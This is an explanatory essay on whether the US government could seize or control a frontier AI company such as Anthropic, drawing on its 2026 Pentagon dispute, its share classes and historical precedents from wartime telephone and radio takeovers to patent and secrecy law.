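# Whether a company can keep control of a transformative technology it builds, and what the law says if a government takes it

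## What it means to own and control a technology

Private companies have built many of the technologies that states depend on, including telephone networks, radio, aircraft and now artificial intelligence. Governments have often wanted more say over these technologies than an ordinary customer gets. Some settled for contracts or regulation, while others went as far as expropriation (a state's taking of private property, with or without payment) or nationalisation (the transfer of a company or industry into state ownership). A government's own law determines how far it can go and what it then owes. American law matters most for AI because the leading AI companies are American.

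Suppose a company spends billions of dollars training a model, and officials come to think that the model could decide a war. The company and the government both claim final authority over it, the company because it claims the right to decide what customers may do with its product, and the government because it claims the right to decide how the country defends itself.

A similar dispute broke out in February 2026 between the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The Pentagon demanded AI for "all lawful purposes", Scientific American reported. Anthropic would not agree to mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, as Nolan recounted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also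 raised the option of compelling Anthropic under the Defense Production Act (DPA), Fortune (2026) reported. That 1950 law lets the president put defence orders first and, within disputed limits, force companies to accept contracts. The dispute concerned the use of Anthropic's technology much more than ownership of the company.

### Four parts of control

People who talk about "owning" a technology tend to run together four things that different parties can hold:

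- Title: ownership of the company, meaning the shares that carry a claim on its profits and assets.
- Direction: the power to choose the company's leaders and settle its course.
- Possession: a working copy of the technology and the means to run it.
- Use: the right to decide what anyone may do with it.

Anthropic's shares almost completely separate ownership from control. The company filed to go public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes most of the resulting structure, and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the employees' shares.

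| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company of seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide | None |
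| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees | Only on specified protections | None |

The offering closed on 20 November. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors paid $83 a share for about 1.1 billion Class A shares, and that seven suppliers and partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid about another $26 billion for Class N shares. The Class N shares gave those seven companies a large ownership stake but no power to direct the company that issued them.

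The holders of the two single shares direct the company. The members of Founder LLC decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so any four of the seven can settle most shareholder votes, as Wise pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026). If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. Issuing new stock does not dilute the Class F share's voting power. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing their say in how the Class F share is voted. That share lapses only when the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days.

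The trust's share has no expiry date. Its trustees (four at the time of the filing, with a fifth seat empty) pick most of the directors, but Popular AI noted that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

In a company with one class of stock, a government that wanted control would have to take and pay for a majority of the shares. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggested that the government could take just Anthropic's Class F and Class T shares, perhaps for far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking. The government would then direct the company while investors kept nearly all the title. Porcaro called the approach fairly novel and thought a court might be sceptical. The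 terms of the Class F share could also be an obstacle, because its vote might lapse three months after a government took over Founder LLC and pushed its members out. Other companies separate title from direction too. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI, for example, holds 26% of its stock and appoints the whole board.

One party can also possess a technology while another claims the right to limit its use. In late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on a platform run by Palantir, a defence software contractor, that was cleared for material up to "secret". Scientific American reports that this was, by public accounts, the first large language model inside classified systems. The military then had a working Claude inside its own systems, but Anthropic still asserted a right to rule out some uses.

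Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic took both offline. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities behind the dispute minor. The company kept its shares, board and models throughout, but for a time it could not decide who used the models.

Someone who possesses a model may also be unable to use it as they wish, because a developer can train it to refuse certain requests, and the refusals remain wherever the model runs. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the pseudonymous writer jhallard imagined the Pentagon winning a contract with no restrictions, then finding that the model itself declined work it associated with automated killing or domestic surveillance. The scenario is invented, but training models to refuse requests is ordinary practice. Someone who has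 the model can try to train the refusals away, but most people with the expertise to do so work for the companies.

### What there is to take

The most obvious asset is the model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Unlike a steel mill, weights can be copied, so a government could take a copy and leave the company with the original. The company would still lose exclusivity, which may be most of what the weights were worth.

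A copy of a model also becomes outdated. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier AI company (a developer of the most capable general-purpose models), guessed that a seized model would fall behind the best commercial ones within a quarter, and that within a year it might trail what capable hobbyists can run at home. If this guess is even roughly right, a government that wants to stay at the frontier also needs whatever produces new models.

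Part of that is hardware, and AI companies rent much of it. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts its computing commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. Some of these agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and a default on certain obligations could trigger other defaults and endanger access to the machines. A state that seized Anthropic would therefore get contracts with cloud companies and equipment lessors, along with the obligation to pay them. It would have to take the rented buildings and chips from their owners. Customer contracts would be even less secure, since customers can cut their usage fairly quickly.

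The technology also includes the training methods, which researchers carry in their heads. According to jhallard, no lab has a settled recipe for a leading model. Results depend on a small number of researchers, on teams that happen to work well together and on a lot of luck. Those researchers can leave, since California employers generally cannot hold staff to non-compete agreements and many of the most important people are already rich. No American power of seizure covers them, so they could quit within days of the government taking the company's shares.

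That argument may be weakening. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research. As the models do more of the work, a copy of the weights contains more of the know-how.

### Why secrecy protects most of it

A company can usually patent a machine it invents, and it gets copyright in the text of a program it writes. Musser's *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026) explains that neither helps an AI developer much. Copyright requires a human author, and a model's weights are produced by a mathematical training process. Patents require an invention specific enough to define in an application, and they do not cover abstract ideas, which can include a description of a new algorithm or model architecture. Progress in AI comes mostly from better selection of data, heavy spending on computing,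 good management and accumulated technical knowledge, very little of which can be patented.

The remaining protection is trade secret law, which covers information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A model's weights qualify, and so do the methods behind them. Publication ends this right, whereas a patent holder can publish an invention and still sue anyone who copies it. Even careful owners leak something, because a rival can train a cheaper model on a better model's answers and reproduce much of its behaviour, a technique called distillation.

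A government can destroy an AI company's trade secrets without acquiring them, by ordering the company to publish them. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets count as private property under the Constitution, so the government may have to compensate the company for such an order. The law on patents is less clear. A federal appeals court ruled in 2006 that patent owners have no constitutional claim when the government infringes, and the Supreme Court in 2018 described patents as "public franchises" that the executive can sometimes cancel.

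### How a state can gain control

The methods below run from mildest to strongest.

- Purchase terms: the state buys the product and writes its own conditions into the contract.
- Licensing: the state forbids a company to build, sell or export without a permit, and attaches conditions to the permit.
- Secrecy orders: the state bars the owner of an invention from publishing or sharing it.
- Compelled orders: the state makes a company accept and fill orders that it would rather refuse, as under the DPA.
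- Exclusion from markets: the state stops its agencies or contractors from buying, for instance through a supply-chain risk designation, an official finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems.
- Shareholding: the state acquires shares, sometimes a golden share, which gives it a veto over named company decisions.
- Temporary seizure: the state runs the business through a war or a strike and then hands it back.
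- Permanent taking: the state acquires the property for good.
- Statutory monopoly: the legislature reserves a whole field to the state, so that no private company may own the technology.

A compulsory licence is a legal order that lets others use a patented invention without the owner's consent, usually for a fee.

The ranking is rough, since a company that sells mostly to the government might survive a year of temporary seizure more easily than a year of exclusion. A state can also combine the milder methods. Contracts, permits, secrecy rules and a friendly director may together let officials steer a company that private shareholders still own, an arrangement known as soft nationalisation.

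### Who may order a taking, and who pays

Eminent domain is a government's power to take private property for public use. American courts treat it as a power every government has. The Constitution limits it through the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which forbids taking private property "for public use, without just compensation".

The requirement that a taking be for "public use" is a weak limit in practice. The Supreme Court reads it to mean roughly a public purpose, and in 2005 it let a city take private homes for a redevelopment plan on that basis. A judge who followed that ruling would have little trouble accepting national defence as a public use. "Just compensation" is the payment owed for a taking, normally the fair market value of what the owner lost. That value is harder to determine for a company's shares.

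The Takings Clause requires the government to pay for property it seizes, but does not forbid the seizure. It exempts no category of property. As Porcaro observed, the government can take land, patents, copyrights and corporate stock. An owner who wants to stop a seizure usually needs an argument that does not rest on the Takings Clause.

An owner's best legal argument against a seizure is that the government lacked the authority for it. A president can act only on power that comes from the Constitution or a statute, and when President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without authorisation from Congress, the Supreme Court ruled against him. If a court finds no such authority, it can order the government to return the property. Once Congress has authorised a taking, the owner can normally sue only for money. Full payment would satisfy an investor who holds Class A shares for the return,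 but not a founder who kept the Class F share solely to have the final say over how people use the technology.

Governments and owners also often fight over payment, which the government does not always owe. It generally must pay when it takes title to property. If it only restricts what the owner can do, the owner has to prove a regulatory taking, meaning a rule that burdens the property so heavily that the government owes payment. Musser noted that courts have also allowed some takings in emergencies without compensation. A government that feared a dangerous model would presumably claim an emergency.

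Several of the milder methods may never raise the question of payment. A company that signs a contract has agreed to its terms, and a government that stops buying has not obviously taken anything. When Anthropic challenged its exclusion from Pentagon work, a district court largely sided with it in August 2026, relying on retaliation and the First Amendment's protection of speech. A divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain risk designation the following month, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

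## Telephone and radio companies, 1917 to 1984

During the First World War, the US government took control of the private radio industry in 1917 and the private telephone and telegraph industry in 1918. By the end of 1920 private companies ran both again, although the largest radio business had a new owner. AT&T, the largest telephone company, lost very little from its year under the Post Office but far more from two later antitrust settlements, which restricted its business in 1956 and broke it up in 1984.

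### The Navy takes over radio

President Woodrow Wilson could take over radio quickly because Congress had already given him the power. Under the Radio Act of 1912, according to notes in the U.S. Code, every station's licence allowed the president, in war, public peril or disaster, to close the station or have the government use it and pay just compensation. Wilson invoked the act on 6 April 1917, the day the United States entered the war. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) recounts that the Navy added more than fifty commercial stations to its own network and closed all the others. Amateurs had to lower their antennas and seal their equipment.

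Patents were a harder problem than stations. The American Marconi Company, AT&T, General Electric and a Columbia University student named Edwin Armstrong each held rights to parts that modern radio needed, so each could block the others. To prevent this, Franklin Roosevelt, then a senior Navy official, promised that the government would cover any company's liability for infringement. The Navy also bought radio companies, partly to combine their patents. Aircraft makers dealt with a similar deadlock by pooling their patents.

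### The Post Office runs the telephones

Taking over the telephones required a new law. Postmaster General Albert Burleson had wanted public ownership since 1913, but a bill for permanent government operation died in committee in early 1918. That summer Burleson and the secretaries of war and the navy asked for a wartime power instead, citing spies and the danger of a telegraph strike. Supporters in Congress presented it as a precaution, and Wilson promised to use it only if the telegraph operators walked out. The House approved the power by 222 votes to 4.

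Wilson signed the joint resolution on 16 July 1918 and used it six days later, even though the union had already called off the strike it had planned for 8 July. The resolution let the president take possession of any telegraph, telephone, cable or radio system whenever he thought national security or defence required it. It required just compensation and an end to government control when a peace treaty was ratified. Burleson's control of the telephone and telegraph lines began at midnight on 31 July.

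The Post Office had nobody who could run a national telephone network, so Burleson told the companies to carry on with the same officers and staff. AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, had felt helpless going into his first meeting with Burleson and let him decide what the company should get ("You fix it, and I'll be satisfied"). Burleson soon came to rely on Vail as a confidential adviser. In December, Burleson handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives. Shareholders kept their title, and mostly the same people directed the company as before the takeover.

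The contract that Burleson approved in October was generous. The government agreed to:

- keep up AT&T's dividend of $8 a share;
- pay its taxes and licence fees;
- maintain the network in its existing condition, with an allowance of 5.72% for depreciation;
- continue the 4.5% fee that local Bell companies paid to their parent;
- cover any losses or injuries that AT&T suffered from the arrangement.

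Janson and Yoo conclude that the government in effect guaranteed AT&T's earlier rate of return and took on all the risk of running the system.

An owner who resisted did much worse. Burleson took over the undersea telegraph cables in November 1918 and wanted rival systems to operate as one. Clarence Mackay, president of the Commercial Cable Company, refused to combine its cables with those of Western Union, its main competitor. Burleson first had Western Union's president manage the cables. When Commercial Cable still refused to cooperate, he stripped its officers, directors and owners of any supervisory role and put a member of his operating board in charge. The same resolution covered Vail and Mackay, and Vail's influence depended entirely on Burleson's goodwill.

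### Higher rates and the return of the lines

Many people had supported public ownership because they expected a government with no need for profit to charge less. Burleson charged more. In August 1918 he introduced an installation fee of $5 to $15, something AT&T had long wanted, and after the armistice he cut it to $3.50 without abolishing it. Long-distance rates rose by about 20% in January 1919, with large discounts for calls late at night. A local increase followed in March, which raised the Bell System's local revenue by about 14%, according to purple motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010). (The Bell System was AT&T together with its local companies.)

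Those increases were smaller after inflation. According to the same history, consumer prices rose 17% a year between mid-1917 and mid-1919, or about 37% in total. But Burleson approved the increases in a single order, while AT&T would otherwise have had to argue for higher local rates before one state regulator after another.

The system still lost money, and under the contract the government had to make up the difference. It owed AT&T about $13 million, of which AT&T forgave $4 million to get a quick settlement. Including payments to the telegraph and independent telephone companies, the Treasury paid just over $13 million in total. Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, told Congress that the system lost money because costs had gone up before rates did.

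By the summer of 1919 hardly anyone outside the Post Office wanted government control to continue. State regulators had lost their power over local rates. Unions had found the government a harder employer than the companies, and when telephone operators struck across much of New England in April, Burleson declared that government employees could not strike. Congress had granted the power only for the war, which was over. Even James Aswell, the congressman who had sponsored the takeover, said he owed an apology if it meant higher rates. Congress voted to return the lines, and the companies regained control at midnight on 31 July, exactly a year after Burleson took them. His rate increases could stay in force for up to four more months.

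Money may have mattered as much as politics. Kingsbury testified that each new telephone required about $150 of investment and that AT&T had installed 168,000 of them in the first quarter of 1919, which works out at roughly $25 million in three months. A government that kept the network would have had to keep raising sums like that. Janson and Yoo draw the general lesson that governments struggle to oversee industries whose technology changes fast and which constantly need capital. Frontier AI fits that description at least as well as the telephone did.

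The year also left AT&T with fewer competitors. In 1913, to settle an antitrust complaint, the company had promised to stop buying direct rivals. But Burleson thought competition between telephone systems was wasteful, so he ordered companies to continue with mergers and approved 34 combinations of competing systems. AT&T's market share had fallen to about half by 1907 and reached 80% by 1934. The 34 mergers can't account for all of that growth, but they support Janson and Yoo's view that federal policy, as well as Vail's ambition, helped restore the monopoly.

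### What the Supreme Court would not review

South Dakota sued its telephone companies in January 1919 to stop them from charging Burleson's rates, which were higher than the state allowed. The state's highest court ruled for the state. Eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to reverse that decision in *Dakota Central Telephone Company v. State of South Dakota* (1919). Justice Louis Brandeis dissented without giving reasons.

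The majority held that Congress's war power authorised the takeover. It read the resolution as allowing complete possession, including the right to all the revenue, and concluded that a state could not set prices for a service the federal government was running.

Opponents had also argued that nothing in July 1918 justified using the power and that the government had acted from improper motives. Chief Justice Edward White refused to consider either argument, writing that at most they showed an abuse of discretion, which was "beyond the reach of judicial power". Congress had let the president act whenever he deemed it necessary. This part of the ruling matters most to a company that hopes to stop a seizure by showing that there is no real emergency.

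The ruling has limits, though. A state brought the case over prices, and the telephone companies, which had signed contracts with the government, told the court they had no interest in the dispute. The justices therefore never decided what the government would have owed an unwilling owner. Wilson also had statutory authority for the seizure, which Truman lacked when he seized the steel mills.

### RCA instead of a naval monopoly

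The Navy wanted to keep control of radio, and ten days after the armistice Representative Joshua Alexander introduced a bill to make that control permanent. Wilson and Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels supported it. But the Navy had few allies by then. It had antagonised the big radio companies and the amateurs, and it was competing with the Post Office, the Commerce Department and the Army for control of the industry.

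The House committee was angriest that the Navy had been buying radio companies. One congressman wanted the Navy to recover $3 million, and there were calls to impeach Daniels. The committee shelved the bill, and Congress barred the Navy from buying any more. A second attempt in July 1919 also failed.

The Navy still would not accept a return to the old arrangement, because it believed that British interests controlled American Marconi. It approached Owen Young, the general counsel of General Electric, about forming a new company under guaranteed American control. This became the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), founded in 1919. Its charter allowed only US citizens to serve as officers or directors and capped foreign ownership at 20% of the stock. Rear Admiral William Bullard represented the government at board meetings. American Marconi exchanged all its assets for RCA stock. RCA, General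 Electric and AT&T then licensed their patents to one another, which ended the deadlock over who could build what. Janson and Yoo describe the result as a monopoly with government approval.

The government got most of what it wanted without owning the company. It had ensured that the owners were American and had a representative in the boardroom, while private investors supplied the capital. American Marconi's shareholders received stock in the successor, so no court had to decide what the business was worth. It is hard to call the exchange voluntary, because the Navy still held the company's stations, but the company's agreement would have weakened any takings claim.

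### The two AT&T decrees

AT&T was too big for an arrangement like that. The government's next serious challenge to it was a 1949 antitrust suit, in which the Justice Department sought to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its equipment manufacturer. The Defense Department, which relied on Western Electric and Bell Laboratories for weapons work, pressed to keep the company whole.

The settlement of January 1956, a consent decree (a court order whose terms both sides accept), kept AT&T intact. In return, AT&T had to stay in regulated communications and government work, which shut it out of the commercial computer business even though its own laboratory had invented the transistor. It also had to license its roughly 7,800 existing patents to nearly anyone in the United States for free, and its future patents for a reasonable fee. AT&T still owned every patent but could no longer stop others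 from using the inventions. It received no compensation because it had consented.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and colleagues, 2017) compared how often outside companies' later patents cited Bell's patents and a control group of other companies' patents. The two groups were matched by age, technology class and number of citations before the lawsuit. In the first five years after the decree, citations to the Bell patents rose by 17% relative to the control group, mostly because of young and small companies. The study found no increase in telecommunications equipment. AT&T was still a monopoly there and bought from its own factory, so a free licence was of little use to rivals, who had nobody to sell to.

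Citations are an imperfect measure of how much later work builds on an invention, because they miss work that nobody patented. If Bell's fields were about to grow quickly anyway, matching would not fully correct for that. Still, the gap between telecommunications and other fields is what one would expect if the licences caused the increase. An equivalent order against an AI company would have to cover its trade secrets as well as its patents.

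The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, and this time the suit led to a break-up. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the department to drop the case, arguing that the military depended on a single national network, but the department continued. Under a settlement announced in January 1982, AT&T gave up its 22 local telephone companies, which became seven regional ones on 1 January 1984. It kept long-distance service, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, and was no longer barred from selling computers. Shareholders received stock in the new companies, so they still owned all the parts, but AT&T's managers lost control of most of the system even though it was essential to national defence.

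### What a president can still close or take over

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) is the modern successor to Wilson's wartime powers. It originally gave the president power over radio stations. Congress extended it to wire facilities in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

| Power over | Trigger | What the president may do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
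| Carriers' traffic | A war in which the United States is engaged | Order carriers to give chosen communications priority | The war |
| Radio stations | A proclamation of war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency, or a need to preserve neutrality | Suspend or amend rules, close stations and remove equipment, or let a government department use or control them | None stated |
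| Wire facilities | A proclamation of war, or threat of war, involving the United States | The same as for radio | Six months after the war or threat ends, or sooner if Congress so resolves |

The president sets the compensation. An owner who thinks it too low receives 75% of the amount and can sue for more. The section provides compensation only for "use or control", so the owner of a closed station would probably have to seek it under the Takings Clause. Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order can be imprisoned for up to a year, or up to 20 years if they meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country.

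JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a commentary by the telecommunications lawyer Frederick Joyce, calls this a broad grant of power with no oversight from Congress. It wrongly asserts that no president has ever used the power. The Code's notes list an order of 10 December 1941 on the use and control of radio stations, which stayed in force until 1947. The commentary's description of the power is more accurate, since the act does not define "war" or "national emergency" and *Dakota Central* suggests that judges would defer to a president's finding. For wire facilities, however, Congress did reserve the power to end control early by a resolution that the president cannot veto. That check may no longer work, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a similar provision in another law.

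Some members of Congress have tried to narrow the section. One bill, summarised in *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act* from Rep. Eshoo's office, would have required an "imminent and specific" threat, the least restrictive response available, and notice to congressional leaders within 12 hours. Senator Rand Paul and a bipartisan group introduced another (Gigafact, *does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies*), but neither bill became law.

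### Whether the power reaches the internet and data centres

Both bills were responses to a fear that section 706 contains an internet "kill switch". The argument for that reading rests mostly on the act's wording. Internet traffic travels over wires and radio links, and the act defines wire communication to include the facilities and services incidental to transmission. Under that definition, a president who proclaimed a threat of war could close a network exchange or put a government department in charge of it. The opposing argument is that Congress wrote these words for telephone exchanges and telegraph offices, and that a court should hesitate to read a 1942 law as granting the power to shut down so much of ordinary life.

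Matthew Conaty, a researcher who has worked for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), worries more about the power to set priorities. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, he argues that a president could degrade disfavoured websites, or slow the data centres behind them, by ordering carriers to put other traffic first. This works only if internet providers count as "carriers". The FCC has repeatedly tried to classify them that way, and a federal appeals court rejected one attempt in January 2025. In a version of its rules on emergency priorities, however, the FCC assumed that the president's war powers could extend to services outside that category.

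The law is harder to apply to data centres that run AI. A data centre used to answer customers' questions over a network at least sends and receives communications, but training a model for months is mostly arithmetic, and calling a data centre used for that a facility "for wire communication" would require an unusually broad reading. Conaty found few recent rulings on how far the priority power goes, so nobody can be confident how a court would rule.

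Even a successful order would give the government less than it might want from an AI company. The government could use or control a facility with its "apparatus and equipment", but would have to pay for that. The section does not mention the information stored there, so a company could argue that its model weights are not included. The power lapses six months after the war or threat ends. An order to close the building would be simpler, since the government would not need anyone who knew how to run it.

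## Defence contractors and the government's right to use their inventions

The US government has seldom needed to seize a weapons maker, because it already controls much of what such a company does. It is usually the biggest customer, and it decides which other countries may buy. Lockheed Martin and RTX belong to private shareholders, but neither can export a missile, or license a foreign factory to make one, without the government's approval. In July 2026 President Trump told a NATO summit that Ukraine would get the right to build Patriots, the air-defence missiles the two companies make. Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley (2026) reported in *Moscow views SpaceX’s Starlink as a grave threat* that he had backed away from the idea by the end of the month, telling reporters, "It's a hard thing to give away that kind of technology."

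The government can also use many of a contractor's inventions without permission, but it has to pay. A company is least able to refuse when it has patented the invention, and somewhat more able when it has kept it secret.

### Using a patent without permission

The main rule is section 1498 of Title 28, the U.S. Code's *Patent and copyright cases* provision. It works like this:

1. The government makes or uses a patented invention without a licence, or a contractor does so for the government with its "authorization or consent".
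2. The owner cannot get an injunction (a court order to stop) against either of them, and cannot sue the contractor for damages.
3. The owner can sue only the United States, in the Court of Federal Claims, for "reasonable and entire compensation".
4. If the owner wins, the court sets the payment, often as the royalty that the two sides might have negotiated.

Independent inventors, nonprofits and companies with no more than 500 employees can sometimes recover their legal costs too. The rule lets the government use any patented invention, whether or not it has a military use. A guide from the Engelberg Center at New York University argues that the government could use the rule to address drug shortages, like the shortage of remdesivir that forced doctors to ration it in summer 2020.

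Congress made the rule in two steps. Nobody can sue the United States without its consent, so before 1910 a patent owner often could not make the government pay for infringement. A 1910 act let owners sue the government in the Court of Claims. But it did not clearly protect contractors, and in March 1918 the Supreme Court allowed a patent owner's suit against a shipbuilder working for the Navy. Manufacturers could then face injunctions during the war. Franklin Roosevelt, who had already promised to cover radio companies' liability, asked Congress for a general solution, and Congress amended the act that July. The Supreme Court later explained that the amendment was meant to "relieve the contractor entirely from liability of every kind", as quoted in Knowledge Ecology International's *History of 28 USC 1498, as reported in Zoltek Corp v US*.

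Congress extended the rule to copyright in 1960 and later to plant varieties and chip designs, but never to trade secrets. That omission matters a great deal for AI companies, which rely mostly on trade secrets. A patent has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, so a contractor can work from the patent. Model weights kept as trade secrets are not published, so even if Congress added trade secrets to section 1498, the government would still have to get a copy of the weights.

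Owners can also lose good claims for reasons unrelated to their merits. The law excludes claims that arise abroad and many claims by government employees. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* describes a suit accusing the government of infringing a patent and copyrighted material covering object-identification software. The government defeated the suit by invoking a privilege that protects national-security information. An owner in that position might still have a claim under the Takings Clause, but that depends on whether patents count as property under it, which is discussed in "Pesticide data, AI training data and banned products".

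### The aircraft patent pool of 1917

When the United States prepared to enter the First World War, the 1918 amendment did not yet protect contractors, and two companies held the most important American aircraft patents. Wright-Martin owned the Wright brothers' patent on controlling an aircraft's balance in flight. Curtiss, the largest manufacturer, held others, including some on seaplanes. A federal appeals court had ruled in 1914 that Curtiss's aircraft infringed the Wright patent, and in late 1916 Wright-Martin asked other manufacturers for a 5% royalty, with a minimum of $10,000 a year.

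Officials responded by threatening to take the patents. *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy* recounts that Representative Lemuel Padgett attached a rider to a naval spending bill in February 1917. The rider allowed the secretaries of war and the navy to acquire basic aircraft patents "by purchase, condemnation, donation, or otherwise", where condemnation is the legal procedure for using eminent domain. Before the bill became law, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the government's aviation research body, wrote to the manufacturers asking what patents they owned. On 23 March it suggested that the manufacturers pool their patents.

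The companies formed the Manufacturers Aircraft Association on 24 July 1917 to run the pool. Members licensed their aircraft patents to one another and paid $200 for each aircraft they built. Of that, $135 went to Wright-Martin, $40 to Curtiss and $25 to the association. The agreement capped total payments to Wright-Martin and Curtiss at $2 million each, a limit Wright-Martin would reach after about 14,800 aircraft. The owners kept title to their patents but gave up the right to exclude other members and accepted a limit on what they could earn.

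According to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*, the patent pool soon held nearly 200 patents and gave the government access to them without separate negotiations or long cases in the Court of Claims. Critics immediately attacked it as an "air trust". It lasted until 1975, when the Justice Department negotiated its end.

Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that government officials invented the patent blockage that historians long said had held up aircraft production until the government stepped in. In their account, manufacturers faced no patent barrier, and the government used its position as by far the largest buyer to get the patents cheaply. A summary from Oxford University Press (2014) adds that the Wrights licensed their patent early and widely. After they won their case against Curtiss, they never stopped him from manufacturing,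 and his company became the leader of the American industry.

Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015) disputes this and says one of the paper's main contentions is wrong. The blog was answering people who used the paper to argue that today's patent system needs no reform.

Curtiss's continued production is strong evidence against the claim that patents had stopped the industry. It is weaker evidence that they caused no trouble, because a manufacturer deciding whether to build a factory would worry that Wright-Martin might later seek an injunction. But the 1910 act already let the government use the patents and pay afterwards. The contractors' exposure was a real problem, but Congress fixed it a year later with an amendment that did not cap royalties, so the caps make more sense as a buyer's attempt to get a lower price. In either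 account, the threat of condemnation was enough, and the government never had to condemn a patent.

### Secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent and Trademark Office screens applications and sends sensitive ones to the defence agencies. If an agency head decides that publication would harm national security, the commissioner for patents must issue a secrecy order. The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) lists three types of order. The mildest mainly controls exports and allows filing in certain foreign countries. Another applies the normal rules for classified information, and a general order covers everything else.

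The patent office cannot grant a patent while a secrecy order is in force. An order lasts for up to a year, but the commissioner must renew it each time the agency finds that the national interest still requires secrecy. During a war or a national emergency, orders continue automatically, and President Truman's emergency declaration of 1950 kept them in force for nearly three decades. The owner can petition for a change and appeal to the secretary of commerce. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, thinks such appeals are unlikely to succeed, partly because applicants may not know why the government picked their invention. The list of sensitive subjects is classified. A version from 1971 included inflatable boats and solar generators.

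Anyone who knowingly breaks an order risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The inventor can also lose the patent and any claim to compensation.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. The government imposed 356 new ones that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and lifted 40. A speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* gave a later total of 6,543 and said that 18 orders in fiscal 2025 were imposed on private inventors with no government connection. Most of the others cover work by the government or its contractors, who have less reason to object.

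An inventor can claim compensation for the damage a secrecy order causes and for any government use of the invention. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* chapter, the claim goes first to the agency that asked for the order. If they cannot settle, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Few inventors are likely to reach that stage, because they have to prove what they would have earned from a product they could not show to customers or investors. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* describes a 1980 case in which the court accepted that lost financing and licensing deals could support a claim. After the trial, the inventor got nothing because the evidence of loss was speculative. A 1994 ruling held that inventors must use this procedure and cannot bring a takings claim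 instead. Congressional investigators had concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real".

These orders probably cover little of what AI companies know, because the process starts with a patent application and a company can keep a training method as a trade secret instead. For atomic weapons, Congress went further and abolished private patents, as "Atomic energy, 1942 to 1964" explains.

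### Rights the Pentagon gets by paying

A fighter aircraft comes with drawings, test results and source code that the manufacturer has never published. The government's rights to this material come from its contracts and, under the Pentagon's purchasing rules, depend mostly on who paid for the development.

| Type of right | When it normally applies | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government paid for all the development | Use, change and share the material for any purpose, including with a competitor |
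| Government purpose rights | Both sides paid | Share it with other companies for government work but not for commercial sale; normally becomes unlimited after five years |
| Limited rights (technical data) | The company paid for everything | Use it inside the government, but generally not give it to another manufacturer |
| Restricted rights (non-commercial software) | The company paid for everything | Run it on one computer at a time, with a few permitted copies |
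| Commercial software licence | The company sells the software to the public | Whatever the company's usual licence allows, unless a term conflicts with federal law |

The two sides can negotiate different terms, and the government gets broader rights to some material, such as operating and maintenance manuals. If officials fail to secure the right data early, the consequences can last for decades. For example, the Pentagon did not obtain all the data it needed to maintain the F-35 fighter and has depended on Lockheed Martin for much of that work.

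Private investors paid for the leading AI models, and companies sell them commercially. The models therefore belong in the last row, where the company's own licence sets the limits on use unless the Pentagon negotiates others. This is why the Pentagon's demand for an "any lawful use" term, covered in "The exclusion of Anthropic", mattered so much.

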